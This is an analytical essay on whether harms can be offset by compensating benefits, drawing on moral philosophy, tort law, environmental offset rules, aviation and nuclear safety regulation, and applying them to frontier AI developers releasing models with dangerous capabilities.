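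John, Askell and Wilkinson, in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, agree with Stefánsson about the weather and argue that judging by prospects would permit other offsets that are clearly wrong. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) takes the middle position that an offset can fulfil some of the duties owed to specific people even if it does not fulfil others.

For regulators, prospects seem the more workable test, because no rule could prevent every change in who gets hurt. The hospital trade clearly fails this test, since anyone can see beforehand that people outside the protected country will be worse off. If the developer paid for protection everywhere, and each person's total risk fell, most of the rights-based objection would disappear. If a risk of 4 in a billion is acceptable because it is so small, it is acceptable without the repairs, so the offset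 does nothing to justify it.

One argument supports sometimes putting the greater good ahead of the people at risk. Berkey suggests in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* that someone who wrongly endangers an unjustly privileged neighbourhood may do better to save lives in poor countries than to compensate the neighbours. Protecting hospital computers to offset a risk would usually benefit rich countries instead, because they have more of these computers.

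### Whether an offset can excuse a serious wrong

John and colleagues describe a man called Marvin who enjoys arson. He burns down a house, killing the family of six inside, then gives a fire-safety charity enough money to prevent at least as many similar deaths. Almost everyone would say Marvin acts wrongly. Yet if the weather works as Stefánsson describes, a traveller who offsets their emissions also harms some people and spares others a similar harm.

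Foerster tests such offsets against several moral theories without choosing between them. On a Kantian theory, for example, people have some duties they must always fulfil, such as the duty not to harm others intentionally, and no good deed can excuse a breach. Duties to help are looser, and a good deed can sometimes make up for an omission, so someone who has helped one stranger may be free not to help the next. On this theory a developer could perhaps choose which safety research to fund, but that funding wouldn't excuse breaching a duty not to endanger people.

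Many people want to allow offsets for small wrongs but forbid them for terrible ones. In *Axiology, Morality, Law*, Alexander holds that carbon emissions can be offset but nuking a city cannot. John and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts offsets that benefit people other than those harmed must either allow them for every wrong, however grievous, or accept an implausibly sharp line between two nearly identical wrongs. They conclude that carbon offsetting fails too.

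Sharp lines are less of a problem in regulation than in moral theory. A speed limit of 50 doesn't imply that driving at 51 is a different kind of act, and a cap of 5 expected deaths doesn't need to mark a moral boundary at exactly 5. A model that could help someone start a pandemic is much closer to the serious end of the scale than a holiday flight because of the number of people it could kill, even though its developer, unlike an arsonist, doesn't want anyone to die.

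### Limits in tort law and research ethics

Stefánsson gives an everyday example of a harm that only one kind of compensation can remedy. If he breaks Abel's window, he can't make up for it by fixing Beatrice's bike. He can't even make up for it by fixing Abel's car, unless Abel agrees.

American tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful injuries, has a similar limit in section 920 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. When a wrongful act also benefits the victim, a court can subtract the benefit from the damages only if the act helped the same interest it harmed, and only to the extent that this is fair. Suppose a surgeon operates without consent and the patient sues over the pain. The surgeon can argue that the operation spared the patient worse pain later, but not that it allowed the patient to earn more.

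Under the rule, a defendant may have to pay more than the net harm, which could discourage some activities that do more good than harm. But the rule prevents the defendant from deciding on the victim's behalf that higher earnings are worth the pain. The hospital trade fits the rule even less well than the surgeon's argument about earnings, because most of the people at risk receive no benefit. And section 920 only determines how much a wrongdoer pays, so it doesn't make the operation lawful.

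Research ethics committees have to decide whether a study's risks are acceptable before it begins. Suppose a trial offers patients a promising cancer drug but also requires a biopsy that serves only the research. Under *component analysis*, a method developed by Charles Weijer and other bioethicists, the committee judges the two procedures separately. The drug has to be a reasonable alternative to existing treatment. Researchers must keep the biopsy's risk as low as they can and justify it by the knowledge they expect to gain. They can't use the drug's benefits to justify the biopsy, even though the same patient receives both.

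Some bioethicists favour other methods over component analysis. US federal regulations don't require it, although under them committees should ignore the benefits of treatment that participants would get anyway. The reasoning behind component analysis is persuasive wherever the procedures can be separated, because the researchers could give patients the drug without the biopsy.

Foerster draws a similar distinction. Stepping on someone's foot because it is the only way to reach five people in danger is not an offset, since the rescue requires the harm. Jeff's donation is an offset because he could donate without eating meat. The distinction matters for AI models that find flaws in hospital software. If defenders could do the same work with a model that refuses biological questions, their repairs are no reason to release one that answers them. If the repairs required the dangerous capability,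 the developer would have a much better argument, but it would be based on the model's benefits rather than on an offset.

### Paying after the harm

In another example from John and colleagues, a man drops a brick on a woman's foot and then pays her hospital bills. He has still wronged her, though not paying might be a further wrong. So compensation at most partly answers the injured person's complaint. It also gives people a reason to be careful beforehand, because they expect to pay for any damage they cause.

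That reason weakens when the damage could exceed everything the payer owns, which lawyers call *judgment-proofness*. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1% annual risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. A safeguard that costs $20 billion a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 billion in expected damage but save the developer only $2.5 billion, so a developer that considered only liability wouldn't buy it.

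Insurance might fill the gap, but it also creates *moral hazard*, the temptation to take less care when somebody else will pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers reduce harm despite that temptation. Insurers can set prices, require precautions, monitor their customers and fund safety research. They have also failed in well-documented ways, for instance by charging too little to win customers, or by encouraging companies to meet requirements only on paper and hide information.

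The article argues that insurers can do the most good where other incentives to be careful are weak. Those incentives seem weak in frontier AI, since developers may be judgment-proof, may be racing for market share and may have overconfident founders. Whether insurers reduce the risk in practice depends on the kind of risk, the customers, the insurers and market structure.

In the article, Cristian Trout favours a narrow legal mandate for frontier AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies tend to exclude. Ideally, the few major developers would jointly own a single specialised insurer that covers them all. The mandate would bar *pure captives*, insurers that exist only to cover the company that owns them, since a developer could otherwise satisfy the law by insuring itself. Trout doesn't expect the market to produce this arrangement without government intervention.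 The company Trout works for underwrites AI risks, but it didn't fund the research.

Even a well-designed insurer can pay only up to a limit. If that limit were $1 trillion, the insurer would cover only a tenth of the damage in the example above, and it would have no financial reason to care whether a disaster cost $1 trillion or $10 trillion. It would still want to prevent the disaster, and some of the precautions it demanded might also make worse disasters less likely. But no insurer will ever have to pay a claim for human extinction, so the prospect of a claim gives it no reason to reduce that risk.

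## Offset rules in environmental law

Environmental offsets in the United States grew out of the Clean Air Act of 1970, which led to national limits on common air pollutants. Many cities missed the deadlines for meeting these limits, and a strict reading of the law would have stopped companies from building any large new source of pollution there. In December 1976 the EPA ruled that a company could build anyway if it obtained cuts at existing plants that more than made up for the new emissions. Congress wrote a version of this ruling into the Act in 1977 and added detailed provisions on which cuts count in 1990.

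### The Clean Air Act offset

The main offset provision is section 173 of the Clean Air Act, in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*. It applies to major new or expanded plants in a *nonattainment area*, an area that misses the national standard for a pollutant. Suppose a company wants to build a chemical plant in a city that misses the standard for ozone, which irritates the lungs. Ozone forms when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides and *volatile organic compounds*, which are vapours from fuels, solvents and other sources. Without controls, the plant would release 400 tons of these vapours a year.

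The company must first limit the plant's own emissions to the *lowest achievable emission rate*. The statute defines this as the stricter of two limits. One is the toughest limit in any state's plan for that kind of plant, unless the company shows that it is unachievable. The other is the toughest limit that such plants achieve in practice. Suppose these controls bring the plant's emissions down to 100 tons a year.

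The company must then offset the remaining 100 tons with cuts in the same pollutant, normally from the same nonattainment area. A state can accept cuts from another area only if that area has an equal or worse official classification and its pollution contributes to the violation where the plant will stand. The cuts must reduce what existing plants actually emit and be in effect by the time the new plant starts operating. The federal government must be able to enforce them before the company gets its permit.

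The size of the cuts depends on how bad the ozone is. The U.S. Code's *Plan submissions and requirements* section sets minimum ratios for volatile organic compounds:

| Ozone area | A plant is "major" from (tons a year) | Minimum ratio | Cuts needed for 100 added tons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Marginal | 100 | 1.1 to 1 | 110 |
| Moderate | 100 | 1.15 to 1 | 115 |
| Serious | 50 | 1.2 to 1 | 120 |
| Severe | 25 | 1.3 to 1 | 130 |
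| Extreme | 10 | 1.5 to 1 | 150 |

In a severe area, the company needs 130 tons of cuts. Suppose a nearby printing works offers to cut its emissions by 160 tons, but the state's clean-air plan already requires 50 of those. Section 173 gives no credit for reductions that the Act requires anyway, so only 110 tons are creditable and the company must find another 20. The full offset then lowers the area's emissions by 30 tons more than the new plant raises them. Congress intended this surplus because total emissions have to fall enough to represent "reasonable further progress" towards the standard.

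The ratio in severe and extreme areas drops to 1.2 to 1 if the state requires all existing major plants to use the best available control technology. Such a state has already secured many of the cuts that a company could otherwise have bought. The ratio can also rise to at least 2 to 1, which is one of the sanctions under the U.S. Code for states that fail to correct an inadequate plan. Companies that build in those states may then have to buy more offsets because the state did not fix its plan.

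To get the permit, the company must also show that every major plant it owns or controls in the state complies with its emission limits or is on an approved schedule to comply. It therefore can't use generous offsets at a new refinery to make up for neglecting an old one. The company also has to compare alternative sites, sizes, processes and controls, and show that the benefits of the new plant significantly outweigh its environmental and social costs.

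If the company didn't have to control its plant first, the plant would emit 400 tons and need 520 tons of cuts at 1.3 to 1. The area's emissions would then fall by 120 tons instead of 30, so a regulator who looked only at the total would prefer to drop the control requirement.

Uncontrolled plant: 400 − 520 = −120 tons  
Controlled plant: 100 − 130 = −30 tons

However, the uncontrolled plant would use up an extra 390 tons of cuts at other plants. The state may need those cuts to meet the standard, and it could require many of them without approving anything in return. If it obtained all 520 tons of cuts and the new plant had controls, emissions would fall by 420 tons. The uncontrolled plant would also release 300 more tons a year in one neighbourhood, which could create a hot spot.

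Strict controls on new plants give owners a reason to keep old, dirty equipment running. The EPA used this argument to defend a much looser rule for changes inside an existing plant.

### Netting inside one plant

Suppose a factory in a moderate ozone area replaces a boiler that emits 100 tons a year with a new one. The new boiler would emit 20 tons with the strictest controls and 100 tons without them. If each boiler counts as a separate source of pollution, the new one needs a permit and the factory has to install the controls. The factory also needs 23 tons of cuts to offset the new boiler's emissions, and shutting down the old boiler provides more than enough. Emissions fall by 80 tons, unless the factory sells its spare credits.

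If the whole factory counts as one source, its emissions haven't increased, so the company needs neither the strictest controls nor an offset. It can install the uncontrolled boiler and keep emitting 100 tons. Salzman and Ruhl describe this form of the "bubble" as internal trading.

In 1981 the EPA allowed states to treat a whole plant as a single source, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the rule. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Court found that Congress hadn't settled whether a source was a single piece of equipment or a whole plant, and that the EPA's choice was a reasonable way to balance clean air against economic growth. In 2024 the Court abandoned *Chevron*'s principle that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but it left the Clean Air Act ruling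 in place.

In 1990 Congress limited netting in areas with serious or severe ozone pollution. A plant there must add up its net emissions increases over five years, and they count as negligible only if the total is 25 tons or less. A company therefore can't avoid review by splitting a large expansion into several small ones.

A plant in these areas can still make an *internal offset*, in which it cuts at least 1.3 tons elsewhere on its site for every ton it adds. If the plant emits less than 100 tons a year, the internal offset exempts the change from the permit conditions. A larger plant that makes the same cut is exempt only from the requirement to install the strictest controls. Both provisions are exceptions to the principle that offsets are required in addition to control at source. In extreme areas, an internal offset can satisfy the offset requirement, but the plant must still install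 the strictest controls.

Netting is reasonable when the factory would otherwise keep the old boiler. The justification is much weaker when the factory would have replaced the boiler anyway, because netting then cancels an 80-ton improvement that would have happened without it. A regulator who sees only the plant's total emissions before and after can't tell these two cases apart.

### Avoid, minimise, compensate: the US wetlands rule

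Someone who wants to fill a wetland in the United States usually needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers under section 404 of the Clean Water Act. Salzman and Ruhl (2005), in *No Net Loss*, explain the order of steps that the Corps and the EPA set out in a 1990 agreement. Applicants must first avoid filling wetlands where they reasonably can, then minimise the damage they can't avoid, and only then compensate for what remains. The agencies kept this order in their 2008 rule on compensation.

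If a developer wants to build a shopping centre on a salt marsh, the Corps presumes that another site is available unless the developer shows otherwise, because a shopping centre doesn't need to be near water. Under the 1990 agreement, the developer can't use a promise to restore another marsh as evidence that the original site is the least damaging choice. If no practicable alternative exists, the developer has to redesign the project, for instance by moving the car park off the wettest ground. Restoring another marsh can then make up for the residual loss, which is the marsh that the developer still has to fill.

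The Corps and the EPA used to prefer compensation on or next to the site and in the same type of wetland. For a shopping centre built on a salt marsh, that meant restoring salt marsh on adjacent land rather than a freshwater marsh elsewhere. They also preferred restoring former wetlands to improving poor ones or creating new ones, and they ranked preserving existing wetlands last. Ranking preservation last fits the principle of additionality, since a preserved wetland might have survived anyway.

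The 2008 rule changed the preferred source of compensation, generally putting credits from a *mitigation bank* first. This is a site where somebody restores wetlands and sells credits to developers, often before the developers cause any damage. In Salzman and Ruhl's example, a developer who fills 25 hectares has to restore 50 elsewhere, but can pay a bank instead of doing the work. The agencies expected banks to bring together money and expertise that small projects lack, and to be easier to inspect than scattered sites. The rule also calls for measurable performance standards, at least five years of monitoring in most cases, and financial guarantees where the work might fail. Audits of whether replacement wetlands work have had mixed results.

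The order is hard to keep in practice. Building around a marsh can spoil the design of a shopping centre on valuable land, so the developer has a strong incentive to argue that avoidance is impossible. Officials may accept this argument because compensation makes the permit system less unpopular. Salzman and Ruhl cite a 1997 study of commercial mitigation banks, which found that regulators tended to relax the first two steps for wetlands of low or middling quality. The finding predates the 2008 rule, but the incentives behind it remain.

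### The Habitats Directive and the Briels ruling

In American wetlands law, "mitigation" covers all three steps, including compensation. In European Union law, the difference between mitigation and compensation determines which legal test a project has to pass. The Habitats Directive of 1992 protects a network of nature sites called Natura 2000. Under Article 6(3), authorities can normally approve a project only if they are certain that it won't harm the integrity of a protected site. They can consider mitigation when they decide this, such as a barrier that keeps polluted water out of a marsh.

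A project that fails this test can go ahead only under Article 6(4), which has three main conditions. The project must have no alternative, and it must be necessary for "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", which can be social or economic. The member state must also take all the compensatory measures needed to protect the overall coherence of Natura 2000, and tell the European Commission what they are.

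The conditions are stricter if the site contains a habitat or species that the directive lists as a priority. The government can then justify the project only by human health, public safety or major benefits to the environment, unless it first asks the Commission for an opinion on other reasons. Compensation is the last condition a project has to meet, and offering a better habitat elsewhere can't make up for the lack of a public interest in the project.

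A government could avoid these conditions if it could describe compensation as mitigation. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this issue in *Briels* (case C-521/12) in 2014. The Dutch government wanted to widen the A2 motorway near a Natura 2000 site. Nitrogen from the extra traffic would damage some of the site's molinia meadows, a type of grassland on wet, nutrient-poor soil. The plan provided for new and larger meadows elsewhere in the site, and the minister concluded that the project would not harm the site as a whole. On that view, the project passed under Article 6(3), and the government didn't have to look for alternatives or show an overriding public interest.

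The Court disagreed because the new meadows would not prevent or reduce the damage to the existing ones. They were therefore compensation, and the authorities couldn't count them under Article 6(3). The Court also noted that the benefits of a new habitat are hard to predict with certainty and take years to appear. It was concerned that authorities could otherwise use so-called mitigation measures to avoid the conditions in Article 6(4).

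The ruling didn't forbid the motorway, but it required the government to justify the damage before it could rely on the new meadows. This requirement can look rigid, because the new meadows were larger than the ones they replaced and an unusually good match, being of the same type and in the same site.

The Court went further in *Orleans* (2016), a case about development at the port of Antwerp. The plan was to develop replacement habitat before the damage occurred, but the habitat wasn't finished when the authorities assessed the project. The Court held that they couldn't count it under Article 6(3) either. Creating the replacement earlier reduces the delay and some of the uncertainty, but it doesn't protect the original habitat.

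### Environmental projects in settlements

The rules above apply to people who ask for permission, while a *supplemental environmental project* follows an alleged violation of the law. As part of a settlement with the EPA, a company agrees to carry out a project that benefits health or the environment, usually in exchange for a smaller penalty. Giles (2015), the agency's head of enforcement, set out the latest version of the policy behind these projects in *Issuance of the 2015 Update to the 1998 U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*.

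The project can't replace compliance. A factory that released toxic fumes without a required filter still has to install the filter, on the same schedule as it would without the project. The project also has to be something that the law doesn't require of the company or anyone else, and that a court would be unlikely to order in the case. The company can't claim credit for a project it had already promised or started.

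The policy requires a *nexus*, a link between the project and the violation. The project has to make similar violations less likely, reduce the harm to which the violation contributed, or reduce the overall risk to the health or environment that the violation may have affected. For example, the factory could pay for asthma screening, but only if the screening mainly benefited the people its fumes had put at risk. The link is easier to establish if the project is within about 50 miles of the violation, but distance alone doesn't determine whether a link exists. The project can address a different pollutant, so the policy is less strict than section 173 about the type of pollutant.

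The policy also limits how much of the penalty a project can replace. An EPA penalty has an *economic benefit* component, which is what the company gained by breaking the rule, and a *gravity* component for the seriousness of the violation. A company that does a project must still pay at least the economic benefit plus 10% of the gravity component, or 25% of the gravity component if that is more. The penalty reduction also usually can't exceed 80% of the project's cost.

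Suppose the factory saved $200,000 by not installing the filter and the gravity component is $500,000, for a penalty of $700,000. A $500,000 project could reduce the penalty by up to 80% of the project's cost, or $400,000, so the factory could pay as little as $300,000. It would still spend at least $800,000 in total, more than the original penalty. With a $1 million project, 80% of the cost would exceed the penalty, but the factory would still have to pay the minimum of $250,000. Because the minimum includes everything the factory saved, it can't profit from the violation and then improve its reputation with a good project.

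Federal policy on supplemental environmental projects has changed with each recent administration. Beveridge & Diamond's *Environmental Enforcement Update* reports that the Justice Department's ban under the first Trump administration effectively ended the EPA's use of them. The department allowed them again in 2022 but required a "strong connection to the underlying violation". Harvard EELP's *DOJ Prohibited Supplemental Environmental Projects (SEPs)* (2025) records that the department withdrew its guidance on their use in February 2025. The Attorney General objected to settlements that directed payments to groups that were neither victims nor parties to the case.

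The EPA then imposed its own ban on 5 December, when Pritzlaff (2025), in *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*, ordered that no settlement include a supplemental environmental project until the agency issues further guidance. The order suspends the projects but does not rescind the 2015 policy. Nearly six months later, Mondaq's *EPA Puts Compliance First* (2026) still described the memo as the guiding directive for the EPA's enforcement work. Crowell & Moring's *Is There a Role Anymore for Supplemental Environmental Projects* points out that states can still use such projects in their own cases.

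Pritzlaff argues more generally that demands beyond what the law requires prolong negotiations and delay compliance. That is a fair concern about any offset a regulator has to negotiate, even if the company's legal duty to comply never changes. But Starfield, a former EPA official who signed the 2021 enforcement guidance that Pritzlaff rescinded, told E&E News in *Trump EPA preaches ‘compliance first.’ Does that mean enforcement last?* that bringing violators back into compliance is not enough. Compliance stops the fumes but does not help people who have already breathed them.

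### Where the rules agree and differ

| Rule | What has to come first | How closely the compensation has to match | When it has to be in place | What it gets the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act offset | Strictest controls on the plant | Same pollutant, normally same area | Before the plant operates | A permit |
| Netting in one plant | Existing limits only | Same pollutant, same plant | Around the time of the change | Exemption from permit conditions |
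| US wetlands rule | Avoidance, then minimisation | Usually similar wetland, same watershed | Before or alongside the damage where practicable | A permit |
| Habitats Directive | No alternatives and an overriding public interest | Whatever protects the network's coherence | No date in Article 6(4) | Approval despite the damage |
| Supplemental project | Return to compliance | A link to the violation | After the settlement, on agreed terms | A smaller penalty |

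Apart from netting, all of these rules treat compensation as an addition to other duties. A company has to control its plant, avoid the marsh, look for alternatives or return to compliance regardless of how much it offers elsewhere. The rules also require additionality in some form. Section 173 and the settlement policy deny credit for what the law already requires, and the European Commission's guidance on Article 6(4) excludes conservation work that member states already owe under the directive. A regulator also has to be able to hold somebody to the promise through a permit, a settlement or a public duty.

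The rules differ most on whether the harmful project has to be worth doing. Netting does not require anyone to show that it is. A private shopping centre can get a wetlands permit if it has no practicable alternative and isn't contrary to the public interest. It would struggle to qualify under Article 6(4), which requires a public interest strong enough to override the protection of the site. Section 173 falls between these two, since a plant's benefits must significantly outweigh its costs but can be ordinary commercial ones.

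These rules also differ on whether a company can pay instead of securing a specific reduction. Under the wetlands rule, a developer can sometimes pay a public agency or nonprofit that will restore wetlands later. Section 173 has a much narrower exception for rocket-engine tests. A test site can pay a fee of up to 1.5 times the average cost of recent pollution controls in the area, but only after it has used every available offset and a federal agency has certified that the tests are essential to national security. The state must then spend the money in the way that reduces emissions most. The EPA's settlement policy bars agreements to spend a set sum on a project that the parties will define later, because nobody could check whether the project was connected to the violation.

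## Compensating measures in safety regulation

Safety regulators often let an operator miss a specific requirement if another measure makes up for it. The compensating measure usually applies to the same aircraft or plant, whereas a factory that needs pollution offsets can buy them from another site. Under most of these safety rules, the baseline is a level of safety and the specific requirement is only the standard way to reach it, so an operator who reaches that level another way has still met the baseline.

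### An equivalent level of safety

A new airliner model needs a *type certificate*, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) approval of its design. Under section 21.21 of the federal aviation regulations, the FAA can approve a design that doesn't meet an airworthiness provision if other factors compensate by providing an *equivalent level of safety*. ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair companies, reproduces the section in its training material. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, has the same wording in a rule on preventing fuel tank ignition.

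Suppose a rule sets a minimum width for emergency exits, and one exit on a new aircraft is slightly too narrow. The manufacturer fits a better slide and shows in tests that passengers get out as fast as they would through a compliant exit. The rule exists to stop people from being trapped, so the FAA can compare this design with a compliant one by how quickly the cabin empties. Section 21.21 doesn't require compensation to address the same hazard as the missed provision, but equivalence is much easier to prove when it does. If the manufacturer offered stronger brakes instead, they might also save lives, but an evacuation test couldn't show whether they made up for the narrow exit.

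The section limits compensation in two ways. First, only airworthiness provisions are open to compensation, so a very safe aircraft still has to meet the requirements on noise, emissions and fuel efficiency. Second, the aircraft can't have any feature that makes it unsafe, which works like a risk cap. If the narrow exit jammed in a fire, no other improvement could make the design acceptable. The manufacturer has to certify that its compensation is equivalent, but under the statute that OpenJurist reproduces, it also needs the FAA's agreement.

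### The Boeing 737 MAX waiver

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading of the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, led software to push the nose down while alarms distracted the pilots. In 2020 Congress barred the FAA from certifying any new airliner design after 27 December 2022 unless it had a modern crew-alerting system. The U.S. Code's section on flight crew alerting requires the system, at a minimum, to distinguish between warnings, cautions and advisories and to help the crew decide what to deal with first.

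Boeing had not obtained certificates for two new versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, as the deadline approached. Claims Journal (2022) reported that Boeing had more than 1,000 orders for them. Some aviation unions warned that keeping the deadline could lead to job losses. Families of people killed in the crashes opposed lifting the deadline, as did Chesley "Sully" Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River.

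In December 2022, Congress lifted the deadline for any design whose manufacturer had applied before 27 December 2020. In return, it required two changes across the whole MAX fleet, at Boeing's expense. One is a "synthetic enhanced" angle-of-attack system, which Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* describes as a third source of data. The other is a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed alerts. A false stall alert sets off the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column, and Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains that silencing it helps pilots work through their checklist.

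FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains that newly built MAX aircraft must have the changes from one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, and that older ones must have them to fly from three years after certification. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* gives the resulting deadlines as October 2027 and October 2029. Some aircraft may fly without the changes for almost seven years after Congress granted the waiver. The FAA approved the MAX 7 in August 2026 and says it first required updates to that model's crew alerting (FAA, 2026).

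Boeing would have had to make some of these changes anyway. Canada had required the switch for the stick shaker in 2020, and AirInsight reports that the European regulator had made the angle-of-attack system compulsory on the MAX 10 that year. According to Aviation Week, many people saw the fleet-wide upgrades as inevitable. Under a strict additionality rule, Boeing would get little credit for the improvements to the MAX 10 and more for a firm American deadline covering aircraft already in service.

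Congress also didn't require anyone to show that the changes were equivalent to the alerting system they stood in for. The changes address bad angle-of-attack data and false alarms, while a modern alerting system helps pilots diagnose many kinds of failure. There is still a reasonable safety argument for the waiver. Pilots who move between 737 models keep the same style of alerts, and the upgrades reach thousands of flights on aircraft that the alerting rule never covered. But both points concern the safety of the whole fleet, and section 21.21 requires equivalent safety in the aircraft that doesn't meet the provision.

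### How much risk a nuclear plant may add

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses numerical guidelines for a similar decision. Plant owners often need its approval to change a plant's licensed design or operation, and some changes make an accident slightly more likely. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes evidence that NRC staff will accept, but owners can use other methods if they justify them. The 2018 revision was still the latest in February 2026, according to NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*.

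The owner starts from a *probabilistic risk assessment*, which combines the ways equipment and people could fail with estimates of how often each failure happens. It produces two main figures. *Core damage frequency* is how often, on average, the reactor core would be severely damaged per year of operation. *Large early release frequency* is how often accidents would occur in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

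| Increase in core damage frequency (a year) | Increase in large early release frequency (a year) | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Considers it only if total core damage frequency is below 1 in 10,000 and total large early release frequency is below 1 in 100,000 |
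| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million | Does not normally consider it |

A request must meet the guidelines for both figures. The boundaries are approximate, and the NRC examines a request more closely as it approaches one of them.

Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 5 in 100,000 a year. Its owner wants to test the emergency cooling pumps less often, which would add 1.5 in 100,000. That increase is above the limit, so the NRC would not normally consider the proposal. The owner therefore combines it with a new backup generator for the pumps, which would remove 0.9 in 100,000.

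Net change: 1.5 − 0.9 = +0.6 in 100,000  
New total: 5 + 0.6 = 5.6 in 100,000

The combined request falls in the middle row of the table, and the total core damage frequency stays below 1 in 10,000. The NRC could therefore consider the request if core damage frequency were the only criterion.

### What the nuclear guide requires beyond the net figure

The NRC expects the owner to quantify each change in such a package separately and address its uncertainty. The changes should normally be related, for instance by affecting the same system, although the guide doesn't rule out unrelated ones. They also shouldn't increase the risk from any *accident sequence* (a chain of failures that leads to core damage) that already contributes significantly to the total, or make a minor sequence significant.

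The request could easily fail that last condition. The NRC gives 5% of total risk as an example of a significant share, which would be 0.28 in 100,000 at this plant. If the less frequent testing added all of its 1.5 in 100,000 to one sequence, and the generator reduced others, that sequence would make up at least 27% of the new total. Even if the generator reduced the same sequence, the remaining increase of 0.6 in 100,000 would be about 11% of the new total. The owner would have to show that the increase was spread in small amounts across several minor sequences.

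The package could also fail the limit on large early releases. Suppose one in five of the added accidents would cause such a release, but only one in 50 of the accidents that the generator prevents would. The package would then add 3 in a million to the risk of such a release and remove 0.18 in a million. The net increase of about 2.8 in a million is well above the limit of 1 in a million, even though the package met the limit for core damage.

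Next, the owner has to test its assumptions. The guide uses mean estimates for the first comparison, but the result should generally hold under reasonable alternatives. If the effect of less testing were 2 in 100,000 under another credible model, instead of 1.5, the net increase would be 1.1 in 100,000, just over the limit.

The remaining conditions don't depend on the calculation. The change must comply with current regulations unless the owner openly requests an exemption, so a favourable net figure doesn't excuse a breach. It must also keep sufficient safety margins and preserve *defence in depth*, the use of several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't cause a disaster. These layers include a robust design, measures to prevent core damage and contain radioactive material, and protection for people outside the plant. They also guard against failures that nobody has thought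 of and that no risk assessment includes.

The NRC prefers equipment to procedures when an owner compensates for a weakness. An owner who removed a generator and promised that staff would connect a portable one would have to show that the plant didn't rely too heavily on staff action. The owner in the example adds equipment to make up for a weaker procedure, which is easier to defend. But fewer tests give staff fewer chances to notice if the pumps are failing more often than expected. The guide calls for monitoring that would reveal such a problem before it endangered the plant, and for the NRC to track the cumulative effect of successive changes.

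The NRC staff chose to allow only small increases in risk, because their estimates are uncertain and new safety problems continue to emerge even in a mature industry. The NRC acknowledges that a rule could, in theory, go further and let owners drop any protection beyond the legal minimum if it did little to reduce risk or cost too much for the benefit.

In July 2026, the NRC proposed to relax part of this system by letting owners approve some changes themselves. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the proposal in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). A change would have to add less than 0.5 in a million to core damage frequency and less than 0.5 in 10 million to large early release frequency. Defence in depth and safety margins would still have to be adequate, but the committee found little guidance on how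 an owner should judge whether they are. NRC staff currently check those judgements when they review a request. The committee supported the proposal overall and recommended early audits of the changes that owners approve themselves.

The proposal would also let applicants depart from some general design requirements by justifying an alternative in the application, without asking for an exemption. That could save time when the alternative is just as safe, but outsiders would find it harder to see where a plant does not meet a standard requirement and what the owner offered instead.

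### Substitutes in vehicles, workplaces and card payments

American vehicle law allows a broader comparison than the aircraft rule. Under section 30113 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Department of Transportation can temporarily exempt a model from a safety standard if complying would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as non-exempt ones. Because the comparison covers overall safety, brakes that prevent more crashes could make up for weaker protection in a side impact. The exemption must also be in the public interest. Each exemption on this ground covers at most 2,500 vehicles sold in the United States in any 12 months and lasts at most two years unless renewed, which limits the damage from a bad comparison.

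Workplace law relies more on the people exposed to the risk. Section 6(d) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act lets an employer apply for a *variance* from a standard if its own method keeps the workplace as safe and healthful as compliance would. Chimney builders, for example, have obtained variances to lift workers in cages on guide ropes instead of in the hoists that the standard prescribes. The employer has to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence and notify its workers, who can take part in a hearing. Workers can also ask the government to change or revoke the variance after six months. The workers at risk can therefore object, unlike most people exposed to the biological risk from an AI model.

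The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, a private standard for companies that handle card payments, calls such a substitute a *compensating control*. For example, a shop whose old payment system can't run a required security feature might cut that system off from the rest of its network and monitor every connection. The shop has to document why it can't meet the original requirement, show that the substitute achieves the same purpose with a similar level of defence, and have an assessor review it every year. The substitute also has to go beyond what the standard already requires for that system. The current version adds that a compensating control can't make up for a task the company missed in the past, so a shop that skipped a security scan six months ago can't make up for it by scanning twice this month.

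Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is stricter when an operator wants to remove protection to save money. British employers have to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means taking a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose gas detectors at a chemical plant prevent £1 million of expected harm and cost £2 million to keep running. If a cost of twice the benefit isn't grossly disproportionate, the owner has to keep them, even though an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would favour removing them. The owner might argue that the added risk is small compared with the saving. The HSE calls this argument "reverse ALARP" (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable") and does not accept it as a reason to reduce protection.

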